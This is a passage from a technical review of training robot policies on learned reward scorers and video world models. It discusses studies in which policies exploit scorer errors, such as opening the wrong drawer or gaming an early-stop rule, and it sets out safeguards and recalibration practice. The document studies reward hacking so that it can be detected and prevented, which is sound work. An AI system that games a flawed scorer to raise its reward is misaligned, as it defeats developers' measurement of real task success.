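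Robometer's overall accuracy did not reveal its weakness on wrong-drawer failures either. On the initial policy's attempts, its area under the ROC curve was 0.85 for telling successes from all failures, but 0.54, barely better than guessing, for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that achieved little, which Robometer recognised easily.

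The mathematics of this kind of training explains the result. If the training includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the ideal outcome is

π_new(τ) ∝ π_old(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β)

where τ is an attempt, r(τ) is its score, π is the probability that the policy produces it, and β is the strength of the penalty. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for the rest. If every attempt got the average score for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, close to what happened. Successes scored slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but that didn't matter, because both could replace the many attempts that scored almost nothing.

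Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that developers can run before training. The test is to label the initial policy's attempts, score them, and check whether the harmful outcome scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. The predictions were right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, they predicted that the policy would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the share of such stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, they predicted no increase, and the share fell from 18% to zero.

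A policy can also learn to exploit the rule that ends an attempt. Robometer's published training recipe stops the robot once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6, and gives a small penalty for every step before that. In the drawer task, this rule stopped 89% of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer but only 73% of successes, so opening the wrong drawer was the more reliable way to finish early.

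Errors in a surrogate do more harm when selection on its score is strong. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's score to rank 20,992 attempts from a second starting policy and its trained versions. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of the attempts but 13 of the top 16. In some simulated runs where training concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, the true success rate fell.

### Other exploited scorers

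General models without robot training can fail more completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained to assemble a nut using a vision-language model's scores earned more and more reward but never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared the success that scorers perceived with true success, and found that policies trained on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed in the same way. The models gave partial credit for appearances, such as a gripper close to an object or lined up with it. Both tests predate GPT-6 Astra, which ranks recordings much better than earlier models, but nobody has shown that its scores stay reliable when a policy trains on them.

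Experiments on physical robots have produced conflicting results for the specialised scorer RoboReward. *RoboReward* (2026), which introduced it, reports that robots learned better from its scores than from those of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though not as well as from human scores. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) used it to train a Franka arm on three tasks, including stacking a cube. The scorer mistook near-successes for successes, people had to keep intervening, and the success rate did not reliably improve. The results could conflict because the second paper was promoting a rival method, but also because the tasks differed, since failing to detect an error of a few millimetres matters more for stacking.

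Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, studied the same problem in training world models rather than policies. They used two general video scorers, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, as rewards and found four ways in which bad videos earned high scores:

- blur, shadow or an obstruction hid the faulty part
- almost nothing moved, so little could go wrong
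- the background became simpler and easier to draw
- the video matched the instruction but broke the laws of physics

Their alternative is an agent built on a vision-language model. It first describes the video without seeing the instruction, so that it is less likely to report what was supposed to happen. It separately lists what the instruction requires, then compares the two, rechecks doubtful frames and tracks how points in the image move. It grades task completion (T), physical plausibility (P) and visual quality (V), each on a scale up to 1, and combines them as

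R = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P)

A clear, plausible video of a robot failing has T = 0, P = 1 and V = 1, so it would still get a reward of 0.30. The agent therefore has a gate that sets the reward to zero if the task failed or if the video doesn't show enough to tell whether it did.

Li and colleagues tested the scorers on 80 clips, of which 60 deserved no reward and 20 showed real progress. The two standard scorers gave some reward to all 60. Depending on the underlying model, the agent rewarded 48 or 51 of the 60 without the gate, and none or three with it. The full agent wrongly gave zero to at most one of the 20 clips with progress. The gate works on these clips, but the results are weak evidence about new ones because the team had revised the agent through 16 versions using the same clips. The correct labels also came from an automatic process rather than from people. Finally,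 the test counts any reward above zero as an error, which puts scorers that were never designed to output exactly zero at a disadvantage.

### When training on a surrogate works

Learned rewards and world models have also made physical robots perform better. Liang and colleagues report that using Robometer, the scorer *CriticHack* exploited, for several kinds of robot learning gave success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternatives. The question is what keeps the training signal accurate enough to produce such gains.

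In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model by reinforcement learning inside a video world model, with a small classifier to judge success. On three tasks with a physical Franka arm, the average success rate rose from 51% to 80%. Each policy had 30 trials per task, or 90 in total, which gives a 95% interval for the gain of about 16 to 42 points. The gain was 50 points for picking up a banana and 17 for opening a drawer. On a less precise arm, the average rose from 16% to 29%.

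Training in a world model can reward a policy for movements that succeed only there, such as closing the gripper near an object that then rises without being grasped. Jiang and colleagues limited this in two main ways. They started many generated rollouts partway through the task, near the point where the policy tended to fail, so errors had less time to build up. They also paused training to run the improved policy in the real task environment and retrained the world model on the results.

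In tests on the simulated benchmark LIBERO, success in the world model kept rising before the pause while success in the benchmark lagged behind, and the two agreed better afterwards. Most of the benefit came from recording the improved policy rather than from having more data. Adding 1,000 recordings of the original policy to the first 1,500 raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 of the improved policy raised it to 82.5%.

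*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also feeds new rollouts back into its world model, and reports that physical success rose by 37 points on one task and 27 on another after two rounds. *VLAW* (2026) retrains both the world model and the scorer on physical rollouts that people have labelled as successes or failures. But one round of training can work without updating the world model or the scorer. In *GroundedDream*, Liu and colleagues kept both fixed, and physical success still rose by 20 points over four tasks with 50 trials each. They had included failed attempts in the world model's training data, but they warn that the policy may eventually reach situations the world model has never seen.

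### Safeguards and their costs

Developers should evaluate a policy with a different scorer from the one that trained it, but this helps only if the two scorers make different mistakes. In the drawer task, RoboReward gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, so it would not have detected the damage from training on Robometer. Training on RoboReward caused just as much damage. A second world model that learned from the same successful demonstrations could also make the same errors as the first.

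Checking task-specific evidence is more reliable. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts and multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's estimate. From their second starting policy, this raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures, while Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. This method requires several hundred labels for each task.

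In simulation, the surrogate can be repaired without labels. After each attempt, the program moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started, re-renders the images and scores them, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. Policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of trials on the real arm and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%, about the same as policies trained on the simulator's measurement. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

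Developers training a policy in a world model can filter out rollouts that look unreliable. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) checks both whether the generated movement matches the commands and whether the task seems to advance. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalises rollouts that appear hallucinated, and its average success on LIBERO was 6.9 points higher than that of a similar method without the penalty. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that a strict filter discards useful training data, while a loose one lets in situations the model can't predict.

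Even with these measures, developers need fresh physical trials. Once they have used a batch of trials to pick a checkpoint, adjust a threshold or decide when to stop training, that batch can no longer give an unbiased estimate of the success rate.

### When to recalibrate

The surrogate needs new paired trials after a policy has trained on the surrogate's scores, or after the developer changes the scorer, the world model or the cameras. A good correlation measured before training isn't enough because, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them.

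A small batch of pairs can detect only large changes in the surrogate's bias. If the surrogate and the robot disagree in about 30% of pairs, as in Hickok's tests, 50 pairs measure the bias to within about 14 percentage points. Comparing 50 pairs from before training with 50 from after measures the change to within about 20 points, and halving that margin takes 200 pairs before and 200 after. The new bias is usually more useful than the change, because the evaluator needs it to correct the new policy's score. Three rounds of training with 50 pairs after each, followed by 100 final trials, would take 250 physical trials, or about ten hours at two and a half minutes each.

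Between these checks, developers can watch for signs of trouble that are easier to measure. The clearest is a surrogate score that keeps rising while occasional physical trials show no improvement. Others are attempts that suddenly get shorter, a gripper that blocks the camera more often, more movement of objects that the instruction doesn't mention, and scorers that agreed before training but no longer do. Developers should also watch the highest-scoring recordings, where exploited mistakes are most common, and a random sample to estimate how common they are overall. If the mistakes are spreading, training more gently will only slow the spread, as Luo and colleagues found with the drawers. The developer should return to the last checkpoint whose paired trials agreed with the surrogate, and repair the reward or the world model before continuing.
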